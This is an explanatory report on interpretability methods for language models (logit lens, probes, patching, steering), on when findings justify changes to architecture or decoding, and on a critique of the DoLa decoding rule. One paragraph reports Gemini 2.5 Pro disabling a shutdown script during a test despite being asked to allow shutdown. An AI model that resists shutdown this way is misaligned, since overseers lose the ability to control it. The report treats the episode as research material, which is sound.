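# When interpretability findings should and should not motivate changes to a model's architecture or decoding

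## How researchers look inside a transformer, and the ways they change it

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. This is hard for language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers design only the training procedure. Training then sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Researchers who examine a model often find what seems to be a fault, such as a fact that appears only in the last few layers or a component that puts most of its attention on a token with no content. Such findings can motivate changes to the model, but whether a change makes sense depends on what the original observation established, which is often less than it seems.

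In this report, a *finding* is a claim about how a model computes something internally, based on an interpretability method. An *apparent deficiency* is a finding interpreted as a fault that limits what the model does. A *fix* is a change meant to remove the apparent deficiency. Nearly all the work covered here concerns one kind of network, the transformer, so both findings and fixes refer to its parts.

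### From a prompt to the next word

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) demonstrates a viewer for model internals using Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continues the prompt with "Austin".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In this model a vector is a list of 2,560 numbers. The vectors then pass through 34 layers, and each layer holds two kinds of machinery, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both compute an update from the current vectors and add it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

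$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention update. This running vector is the *residual stream*. There is one at every token position, and at any depth it equals the initial vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative, but no layer wipes the slate clean.

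Attention moves information between positions. Each module contains several heads working in parallel, and each head derives three smaller vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", a head compares the query there with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total of the exponentials. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. A large attention weight can have little effect if its value vector is tiny, so Zahedi and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of its value vector when they trace where information came from.

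The MLP works on each position separately. It projects the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects back. Barez and colleagues give a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. The Dallas prompt needs both attention and MLPs. It never mentions Texas, so the model has to supply that link from its weights, and whatever it computes at the position of "Dallas" has to reach the position of "is", where it produces the answer.

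At that last position, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the *output matrix* (also called the unembedding matrix), which yields a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities, here 92% for "Austin". A *decoding rule* then picks a token, for instance the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The model appends this token to the text and repeats the process.

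### Four ways of looking

Recording the residual stream for every token after every layer gives a grid, with tokens as columns and layers as rows. Two of the common methods read the values in this grid, and two change them.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in 2020. It takes a vector from the middle of the grid and passes it through the model's final rescaling and output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of words at that layer. The method needs no training. Because the stream is a sum, one can also pass the contribution of a single layer or head through the output matrix to see which words it promotes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this variant direct logit attribution.

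On the Dallas prompt and 24 others like it, all of which Gemma answers correctly, the state entered the logit lens's top five at the city's position only around layer 22 (the median), two thirds of the way up the model. Zahedi and colleagues found the state in the top five from about layer 7 when they used the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates, averaged over many texts, how a small change at that layer alters the final output at the same and later positions. They explain that the logit lens picks up what a position is about to predict as its own next word. The next word after "Dallas" is "is", so "Texas" need not look like an output there, even if the model already represents it for later use. The comparison covers one model and one phrasing, but it is enough to show that a word's late appearance in the logit lens does not establish that the model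 computes it late. More generally, Barez and colleagues note that the logit lens relies on the assumption that intermediate vectors already have the format the output layer expects.

A *linear probe* drops the assumption about format and learns the readout. To ask where the model represents the state, one would collect many prompts about cities, record the vector at the city's position in some layer, label each with its state, and train a simple classifier

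$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

to predict the label from the vector, with $g$ usually a softmax. High accuracy on new cities means that the information is there and that a linear function can get at it. Even this modest claim needs a control, because a classifier with enough freedom can succeed by its own efforts. The usual one assigns random labels and trains a second probe on them, and the gap between the two accuracies, the probe's selectivity, is the part that says something about the model. Low accuracy is weak evidence of absence, since the model may store the property in a form that the probe cannot express.

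What a probe cannot show is that the model uses what the probe finds. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the classifier may have latched onto something that merely goes along with the label. The same holds for a lens, and here the Dallas prompt offers a neat demonstration. "Texas" becomes readable in two places: at "Dallas", and from layer 23 at the final "is". Zahedi and colleagues edited both, removing the part of the vector that reads as the original state and adding another state in its place. At the city's position the edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of US questions. At the final position it did so in at most 8%, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". So the word was legible in both places, and only one of the copies fed the search for a capital. (Strictly, the failed edit rules out only the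 direction that the lens picks out. The model could hold the state at the final position in some other form as well.)

*Activation patching* is the standard way to test for use. One runs the model on a source prompt, saves an internal activation, then runs it on a destination prompt and overwrites the corresponding activation with the saved one. The rest of the computation proceeds as normal, and the researcher measures how far some output, such as the logit for "Austin", has moved. In formal terms the effect of a set of components $S$ on prompt $x$ is

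$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ the chosen measure and $\tilde h_S$ the replacement. With the same question about Oakland as the source, copying the vector at the city's position into the Dallas run changed the answer at any layer up to 24 and did nothing from layer 25 on. Copying the vector at the last position had exactly the opposite pattern. Around layer 25, then, what the answer depends on has moved from one position to the other.

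The direction of copying determines what a patching experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes "noising", which puts an activation from an altered prompt into the normal run to see what breaks, from "denoising", which puts a normal activation into the altered run to see what is restored. Noising tests whether the activation was necessary and denoising whether it was sufficient, and neither implies the other. If a result needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone in the altered run won't recover the result, because B's activation is still altered, but breaking either one in the normal run will disrupt it. If either A or B is enough by itself, breaking one of them leaves the answer intact, and a researcher who runs only that test will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

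A patch detects only what differs between the two prompts. The Dallas and Oakland prompts ask for a capital in the same English sentence and differ only in which American city they name, so comparing them cannot reveal which parts of the model handle English or capitals. A patched vector also carries the results of every earlier layer, so a successful patch at layer 20 does not show that layer 20 computed those results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of corruption and of measure could change the interpretation, and reported tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states outside its normal range.

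The most fundamental limit on causal claims from patching is that an intervention gives a component a value it would not have had if left alone, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. A run on the Dallas prompt with one vector from the Oakland prompt never occurs in ordinary use. Patching that vector shows what a change at that spot can do, but it doesn't show how much the spot contributes in an ordinary run or whether the model falls short there.

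*Ablation* is the bluntest of the four methods. It removes a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and records what gets worse. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher might remove a single attention head and measure the change in the probability of "Austin". Ablation is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but without one, a drop may mean either that the head carried the state or that it helped with something as general as recognising an English sentence. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that single heads, like single neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things, so removing a head removes all of those responses. Using the average is somewhat gentler than using zero, which has no special meaning in a network, and Mueller and colleagues find that the replacement value strongly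 affects which components appear important. If ablation changes nothing, the component may be idle, or another may have compensated for its loss. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any ablation with the removal of random components of the same size, a simple check that guards against mistaking general damage for a specific discovery.

### Four places to make a change

A fix can change the decoding rule, the activations while the model runs, the weights after training, or the architecture before training begins. Each successive option takes much more work and is harder to undo.

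Changing the decoding rule alters how a network's scores (logits) become words without changing the network itself. One can blend the logits with those of a second model that favours a desired attribute, which *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) calls fusion decoding, or contrast the logits from a late layer with those from an early one. Both methods add computation for every token, the first by running a second model and the second by performing an additional readout. Restoring the old rule undoes the change, but the method is limited because a decoding rule can only reweigh scores that some forward pass has already produced.

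To change activations at run time, the usual tool is a *steering vector*, a direction that one adds to the residual stream to push behaviour one way. A common recipe takes the average activation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over examples of the unwanted one:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{wanted}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{unwanted}], \qquad \tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

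The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Building the vector requires a set of contrasting examples and a search for a layer and strength that work, but no training, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model exactly. Steering is also a causal test, but as with patching, the added vector may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The main complaint in practice is brittleness. Barez and colleagues report that vectors built from one set of examples often have weaker effects on related tasks. Anyone serving the model must also keep adding the vector during generation, which is one reason *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts steering vectors into weight edits that leave the standard forward pass unchanged.

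Changes to a trained model's weights range from fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, to narrow edits such as ROME, a 2022 method that adds a simple correction to one MLP matrix to replace one fact. These changes persist and usually add no computation when the model runs. Anyone who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore them, but can't reverse the change for others who have already downloaded the new ones. Side effects are a larger worry, because the same weights serve many purposes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which changing a very small number of neurons substantially degraded a model's overall language performance.

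An edit can remain in a model's weights and still lose its effect on behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them further. An edit that suppressed refusals lost on average 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under reinforcement learning from human feedback. The later training reversed only about 0.4% of the edit itself and mostly offset its effect through other changes to the weights.

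An architectural fix changes the model's design, for example by adding a connection between layers or changing how attention weights are computed. In its pure form, it requires training the model from scratch with the change in place, and a fair comparison requires a second full run without it. Removing the change afterwards does not restore the old model, because the other weights were trained with it in place. The new design may also perform worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, architectures that enforce transparency by design typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Controlled comparisons of architectures are therefore rare. Barez and colleagues say the same of experiments on training data, which also require full training runs. They cite as a notable exception a project that trained three separate 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each to learn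 how filtering the data would affect them.

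## The argument from a finding to a fix, and its five premises

An engineer who examined Gemma with only the logit lens might reason like this. On questions like the Dallas one, the state typically appears only around layer 22 of 34, which leaves few layers for finding the capital. An extra connection that carries the state back to an earlier layer might therefore help.

Many proposals to change a model rest on an argument of this shape. In full, it has five premises:

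1. The pattern is in the model, and the instrument did not produce it.
2. The pattern does harm, so the model would do better without it.
3. Changing that part of the model changes its behaviour as intended.
4. The model has no other route that makes the fix needless or undoes it.
5. The fix beats simpler alternatives, and does so on models other than the one studied.

If any of them is false, the finding no longer justifies the fix, however solid the other four are.

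### How each premise can fail

The engineer's argument fails at the first premise. The Jacobian lens detects the state much earlier, so the delay that the new connection is meant to fix mostly doesn't exist.

Image models offer a more visible example. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers can start from an image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to make the neuron respond more strongly. They follow the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. The resulting pictures often contain fine, noisy patterns, such as checkerboards. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain that the gradient calculation can itself create the checkerboards, because it gives some pixels many times the weight of their neighbours for no good reason. Shifting the image between steps cancels part of the pattern without changing the network. A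 researcher who thought the neuron had learned to detect checkerboards would try to fix a problem the neuron doesn't have.

Even if the state did arrive late, Gemma answered every test question correctly, so there was no error to fix. To support the second premise, the engineer would have to find questions that the model gets wrong and show that the late arrival causes those errors.

A part can even contribute almost nothing without limiting the model's performance. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, removed one of the large layers near the output of AlexNet, the image classifier that had won the ImageNet competition the year before, and retrained the network. The top-5 error, which is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, rose only from 18.1% to 18.4%. When they instead enlarged this layer and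 the one before it to 8,192 units each, the error stayed at 18.1%, so a lack of capacity in these layers does not seem to have been limiting the network's accuracy.

The third premise fails if the engineer's connection reads the state from the wrong place. A connection from the final position, for example, would pass back the copy of "Texas" that the search for a capital doesn't use.

The fourth premise fails if a change works at first but later loses its effect. For example, supervised fine-tuning mostly offset the refusal-suppressing edit in the study by Glass and colleagues.

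For the fifth premise, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which a fix to the internals would have been a waste of effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, with a warning that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation, and one could imagine hunting for a matching direction in the activations and steering against it. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused: it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. They added a statement to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then complied every time. (The second premise is in trouble here too, since the suspected drive was probably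 not what caused the behaviour.)

### Four kinds of routing around

The fourth premise is the hardest of the five to check, because a model can work around a fault or a fix in four different ways that require different experiments.

*Compensation within one forward pass* occurs when a researcher disables a component and other components in the same run make up for part of the loss, without any change to the weights. This is usually called self-repair, and Google DeepMind lists it among the reasons why causal interventions fail to give clean information. It can make an important component look dispensable, and it can weaken a fix that acts on that component alone.

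*A substitute learned in training or gained with scale* involves new weights. A model may come to solve the problem by other means as training continues, or a larger model may have enough layers and heads that the original shortage no longer matters. The only way to find out whether either happens is to train models with and without the fix, for longer and at more than one size. Pointing out that a substitute is possible isn't enough, because the model may not learn it. In the image generators that Odena and colleagues studied, the weights could in principle have learned to balance out a flaw in the design, but they never quite did.

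*Reasoning in written text* lets a language model get past a limit of a single pass. If Gemma first writes "Dallas is in Texas", "Texas" enters the next pass at the bottom layer as an ordinary token. Every layer can then help find the capital, however late the state appeared in the earlier pass. This affects how far a finding generalises, because much of the evidence comes from prompts that call for one immediate word. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticise many mechanistic studies of language models for this in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, and point out that real use involves generating many tokens. A fault that lowers a model's accuracy on one-word answers may lower it only slightly when the model can write out its steps.

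*Escape from a constraint* happens when a fix blocks one way of doing something and the model learns another way that the fix allows. For example, one remedy for the checkerboard patterns in image generators is to choose layer sizes that spread the computation evenly over the pixels. Layers of these sizes don't produce the pattern by default, but models that used them often learned weights that brought similar patterns back. The other three kinds of routing around can make a fix unnecessary, whereas in this kind the fault returns with the fix still in place.

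### Tests for whether a fix has held up

A published improvement is only the start of the evidence for a fix. A fix has *held up* if it passes six tests:

- The gain is larger than the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed, after a correction for the number of fixes tried.
- The gain shows in tasks that people want done, and not only in training loss or some internal measure.
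- The fix beats simple alternatives at similar cost, such as a better prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, more data or a wider layer. It also beats a placebo control, a change of similar size or with similar side effects that lacks the supposed mechanism.
- Unrelated abilities stay intact.
- The fix works on models that its developers did not use to design it, including larger ones.
- The effect survives retraining. For an architecture, this means training from scratch with several seeds, and for an edit to the weights, further fine-tuning.

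If nobody has tried a fix at a larger scale, we don't know whether it works there.

Orgad and colleagues propose several of these criteria and warn against comparing interpretability methods only with one another. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often beat methods derived from interpretability. For architectures, the tests come mainly from Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 20 versions of a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, one standard and 19 modified, on the same 23 billion tokens with the same training settings, then compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

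Three training runs of the unmodified model, with different seeds, scored 48.2%, 48.2% and 48.5%. Most of the modifications that scored higher gained half a point or less, which in a single run could easily be luck. Six of the 19 modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, but with that many comparisons some will look good by chance. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, two improvements remained significant. Softpick, which changes how attention weights are computed, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalisation steps, gained 0.7. Five modifications were significantly worse than the baseline.

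Even the winning methods' results are less certain than this suggests, because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. A more cautious comparison of three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs gave p = 0.0053, which is above the corrected threshold of about 0.0026. At 3 billion parameters, Softpick trained normally, but HybridNorm broke down with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method, so HybridNorm might have worked with different ones.

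The study also shows why training loss is a poor substitute for task accuracy. Replacing the softmax in attention with a function that scores each position separately raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues chose their modifications to cover different parts of the transformer, not because the modifications came from interpretability research. Their result is therefore a rough guide to how likely any plausible architectural change is to help. The odds were already poor in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), for which Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 earlier modifications on models of about 220 million parameters and found that many did not improve performance.

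### Two early successes with image models

Zeiler and Fergus's work on AlexNet is the clearest early example of a finding that led to a better architecture. AlexNet slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each one matches at each place. To see what a unit responded to, Zeiler and Fergus set all other activations in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, back to pixels.

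The pictures showed two problems. The first layer's filters covered very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The second layer had aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns that arise from sampling an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced these to the first layer's stride, the distance its filters moved at each step, which was four pixels. They reduced the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride to two. The new pictures were cleaner, and the top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% in their replication of AlexNet to 16.5%. With five networks combined, the error was 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for five of the original networks.

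Most of the premises look sound here. Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures of what each unit detects by covering parts of an image with a grey square. A unit's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the structure shown in its picture, so the pictures reflected what the units responded to. The network was also unlikely to route around a loss of detail in the first layer, since each layer in AlexNet receives input only from the one before, and the lost detail cannot reach later layers by another path.

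It is less certain how much of the gain came from the resized filters. The improved network also replaced some sparse connections in the middle layers with dense ones. AlexNet had the sparse connections only because its designers split it across two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus report no run that separates the two changes and no variation between seeds. Simple alternatives did about as well. The original AlexNet reached 16.6% error when its developers trained it on additional images, nearly the same as the redesign, and widening the middle layers of the redesigned network lowered the error further, to 16.0%. The features transferred impressively to other image collections, but the comparison was with older methods, not an unmodified AlexNet, so it doesn't show whether the fix helped.

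Odena and colleagues studied a fault that anyone could see in images generated by neural networks, which often had a faint checkerboard pattern, most obvious in areas of strong colour. These networks build a large image from a small one, commonly with an operation called deconvolution, in which every point of the small image contributes to a square patch of the larger one. If the patch width is not a multiple of the spacing between patches, some pixels receive more contributions than others. For example, along a single line, patches that are three pixels wide and start every two pixels cover pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on, so pixels 3 and 5 receive two contributions and pixels 2, 4 and 6 only one. In two dimensions the patterns along the two axes multiply, and some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others.

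The fix replaced deconvolution with two steps, enlarging the image by copying each pixel to its new neighbours and then applying an ordinary filter. The experiments isolate the cause unusually well. With deconvolution in the last two layers, the images had artefacts at two scales. The coarser artefacts disappeared when only the last layer used deconvolution, and both kinds disappeared when no layer did. The same differences appeared in untrained networks with random weights, which rules out the training method as the source. The fix also removed the artefacts from a different type of network, which repaints photographs in an artist's style.

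The evidence consists of sample images, with no benchmark scores or repeated runs, so it doesn't meet the full set of tests. It is still stronger in one respect than the AlexNet case, because the fault was in the output from the start and nobody had to argue that an odd internal pattern was harmful. The diagnosis also came from analyzing the operation, not from a reading of learned activations that might have been wrong. Few findings about language models have either advantage.

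### What findings are good for: three views

Researchers disagree about how much such findings should influence model design. Orgad and colleagues think that interpretability should be judged by the actions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its insights inform decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability and that people would not otherwise have made. Part of their case is that some failures, such as hallucination and bias, persist as models grow, and ordinary evaluation detects these failures without revealing their cause. Even a partial explanation, they argue, can rule out some fixes before a training run. Their example is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They say the discovery of these heads directly influenced Mamba, a language model architecture without attention.

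The other part of the case is that requiring an explanation to produce a predicted improvement tests its truth more strictly than requiring it only to seem coherent to other specialists. This is right, but a fix can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the finding that inspired it. The improvement therefore supports the explanation only if a placebo control does not produce the same improvement.

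It is hard to measure how often interpretability has changed models. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried in *From Insights to Actions*, using a citation network of 185,384 papers, built around two leading conferences on language processing, and a survey of 138 people in the field. Other researchers often cite interpretability and analysis papers, but mostly as background. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the area, 28 were not highly influenced by any such work, according to the labels the search engine Semantic Scholar assigns to citations. In the survey, 31% of respondents considered such work unimportant for engineering large language models. Orgad and colleagues summarise the study as showing that researchers who cite interpretability work mostly do not credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

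There is also evidence on the other side. More than a third of the papers from outside the area that were highly influenced by one of its ten most-cited works proposed a new method. But Mosbach and colleagues include any analysis of how language models behave in the area, and one of their examples is bias-reduction methods that build on datasets of stereotypes. Findings about internals therefore account for only part of that share. The study also leaves out the main machine learning conferences and the blogs where much of the work on internals appears, so it may have missed influence there.

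Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a reason to expect little from hand-designed fixes. Researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were constant, in which case building in their own knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Doing so is satisfying and helps for a while, but then computing becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, above all search and learning, overtake the careful design. Massive search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made edge detectors.

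Sutton's argument applies here too, although Sutton does not discuss interpretability. A connection that brings "Texas" to an earlier layer builds in an engineer's idea of how a network ought to reason. It may help a model of today's size, as Sutton's account would predict, but become useless in a larger one.

Later measurements support this view in part. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much more computation the models then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. A fix that looks good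 on its own may therefore add little to a model that already has other improvements.

But the largest gain came from an architecture. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, and a better balance between model size and training data. They extrapolated the 88% to far larger training runs from models with at most 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. So design can matter a great deal when it changes how well a network uses additional computation. Sutton's argument is instead a reason to doubt a fix that supplies one particular piece of the solution.

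Potts (2025) replies similarly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that fixes inspired by interpretability need not be highly customised. For example, early transformers marked each token's place in the text with an absolute position. Researchers who studied the limits of this scheme replaced it with others that helped make very long inputs possible, and Potts argues that scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. Gundlach and colleagues found that newer position schemes only slightly reduce the computation needed to reach a given loss, but that measure need not reflect how well a model handles longer texts. The reply is weaker because Potts counts this work as interpretability "in a broad sense", which includes almost any careful study of a network, so the example supports analysis in general more than it supports lenses and probes.

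Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind bases its view on its own disappointing results. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For months the team made these reconstructions more accurate without learning whether the tool was useful. It learned far more from proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal the team cannot yet test directly. For instance, the team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but worked less well than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or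 change.

On this view, a finding is a hypothesis that should be believed if it predicts the result of a test that does not itself depend on interpretability concepts. A method is worth using if it beats the simplest alternatives that might work, starting with a prompt. The team concedes that a method can overfit to such proxy tasks and miss the real goal. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, whose work Google DeepMind praises, prefers to explore freely rather than let these tasks guide research from the start, and finds them useful mainly as a final check. The two teams disagree about how to make discoveries, but both would want to see the test by the time someone proposes changing a model because of a finding.

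## Contrasting early and late layers to make answers more factual

A language model can give a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. Asked for the capital of Washington State, it may answer "Seattle", the best-known city there, while giving "Olympia" almost as high a probability. *DoLa*, short for "Decoding by Contrasting Layers" (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), proposed a decoding rule to make the correct answer more likely in such cases. It builds on the finding that words that merely sound right have a high probability from the early layers on, whereas facts enter the predictions only in late layers. One interpretation is that this is a deficiency, because a fact has too few layers left to overtake a plausible mistake. DoLa therefore favours words whose probability grows between an early layer and the last one.

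The case for DoLa depends mainly on the first premise, that the pattern is in the model and not created by the method used to read it. DoLa reads early layers through the output matrix, much as the logit lens does, and the logit lens showed "Texas" appearing in Gemma far later than it actually did.

### Where the finding comes from

Chuang and colleagues studied LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model. They turned the vector at each layer into a prediction of the next token and measured how much it differed from the final layer's prediction. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing into the last few layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the predictions hardly changed after the middle of the model.

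Chuang and colleagues ran a larger check on about 3,250 examples in which annotators had marked the names. For each token, they noted which layer's prediction differed most from the final layer's. It was the bottom layer for 76% of tokens outside names but only 36% of tokens in names. For another 59% of tokens in names, it was layer 20 or higher.

So LLaMA-7B settles on names late, but this doesn't show that its predictions change from false to true. A late layer could replace one wrong name with another, or raise right and wrong names together. DoLa requires that the wrong answer is already strong in an early layer and the right one is not.

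### How DoLa scores a word

Let $q_N$ be the model's ordinary distribution over the next token, from the last layer $N$, and let $q_j$ be the distribution from multiplying the vector at layer $j$ by the output matrix and applying a softmax. For every new token, DoLa picks the early layer $M$ whose distribution is furthest from the final one:

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j).$$

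The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when no token has positive probability in both. The user selects $\mathcal{J}$, a block of layers such as the upper half of the model, using validation data. The idea is that a layer very unlike the final layer probably comes before the model adds the fact.

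DoLa then scores each token by the logarithm of its growth:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \ln \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w),\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A softmax over these scores gives the new probabilities. The second line is the plausibility cut-off. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value Chuang and colleagues used, it excludes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. Without this cut-off, a nonsensical word could get the highest score just because its probability rose from one tiny value to a slightly larger one. The cut-off comes from contrastive decoding, an older method that compares a large model with a small one. Because DoLa tends to produce repetitive text in long answers, Chuang and colleagues also added a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

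Suppose the last layer gives Seattle 45%, Olympia 35% and Tacoma 1%, and spreads the other 19% over a few dozen words. The cut-off is 4.5%, so only Seattle and Olympia remain as candidates. The table compares two possible early layers, one that already favours Seattle and one that gives all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary the same probability.

| | Seattle | Olympia |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 45% | 35% |
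| *Informative early layer* | 40% | 5% |
| Log-ratio | 0.12 | 1.95 |
| DoLa's probability | 14% | 86% |
| *Uniform early layer* | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Log-ratio | 9.57 | 9.32 |
| DoLa's probability | 56% | 44% |

With the informative layer, DoLa corrects the answer because Seattle's probability has barely grown, while Olympia's is seven times as high as before. The cut-off matters here too. If Tacoma's probability had started at 0.01%, it would have grown a hundredfold, and without the cut-off Tacoma would have scored higher than both.

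With the uniform layer, DoLa subtracts the same number from every log probability, so the ranking can't change. Only the cut-off can still affect the output, and it has no effect under greedy decoding, where the decoder always picks the most likely token.

Unfortunately, if both layers were candidates, DoLa would pick the useless uniform one, because it chooses the layer whose distribution diverges most from the last layer's. A uniform distribution is about as far from a confident one as the measure allows. In the example, the uniform layer's divergence from the last layer is close to 0.69, while the informative layer's is below 0.4.

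### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Their main benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model scores each listed answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. MC1 is how often the best true answer scores higher than every false one, and MC2 is the share of probability given to true answers.

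On the 7B model, MC2 rose from 40.6% to 63.8%, and on the three larger models it rose by 13 to 22 points. But MC1 on those three models changed by little more than a point, and on the 33B model it fell. It's odd that true answers gained so much probability yet ranked first no more often.

In a different test, the models wrote their own answers, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 classified these as true or false and as informative or not. DoLa raised the combined score by 12 to 17 points, partly by reducing refusals. The models were prompted to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, which counts as true but uninformative. LLaMA-33B gave this reply to 38% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 8% with DoLa. Its truth score fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while its informativeness rose from 69% to 92%. But if every refusal counted as true, the share of true answers among the questions it attempted rose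 from about 39% to 53%. The other three model sizes show similar increases, so fewer refusals can't be the whole explanation for the higher combined score.

DoLa's gains on other benchmarks were smaller. It added up to about 4 points on FACTOR, where a model picks the one factually correct continuation of a news or Wikipedia passage from four options. It added 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. On school maths problems (GSM8K), it added 1 to 3 points except with the 7B model, which did slightly worse. DoLa slowed generation by at most 8%.

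In one control, Chuang and colleagues picked early layers at random, and the three larger models did worse on FACTOR than with ordinary decoding, so the choice of layer matters. But in another, always contrasting with the bottom layer raised the 7B model's MC2 on TruthfulQA to 61.7%, nearly as high as full DoLa. The bottom layer contains only the embedding of the latest token, before any attention to the question, so most of the MC2 gain did not require finding where facts enter the model's computation.

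### The missing softmax

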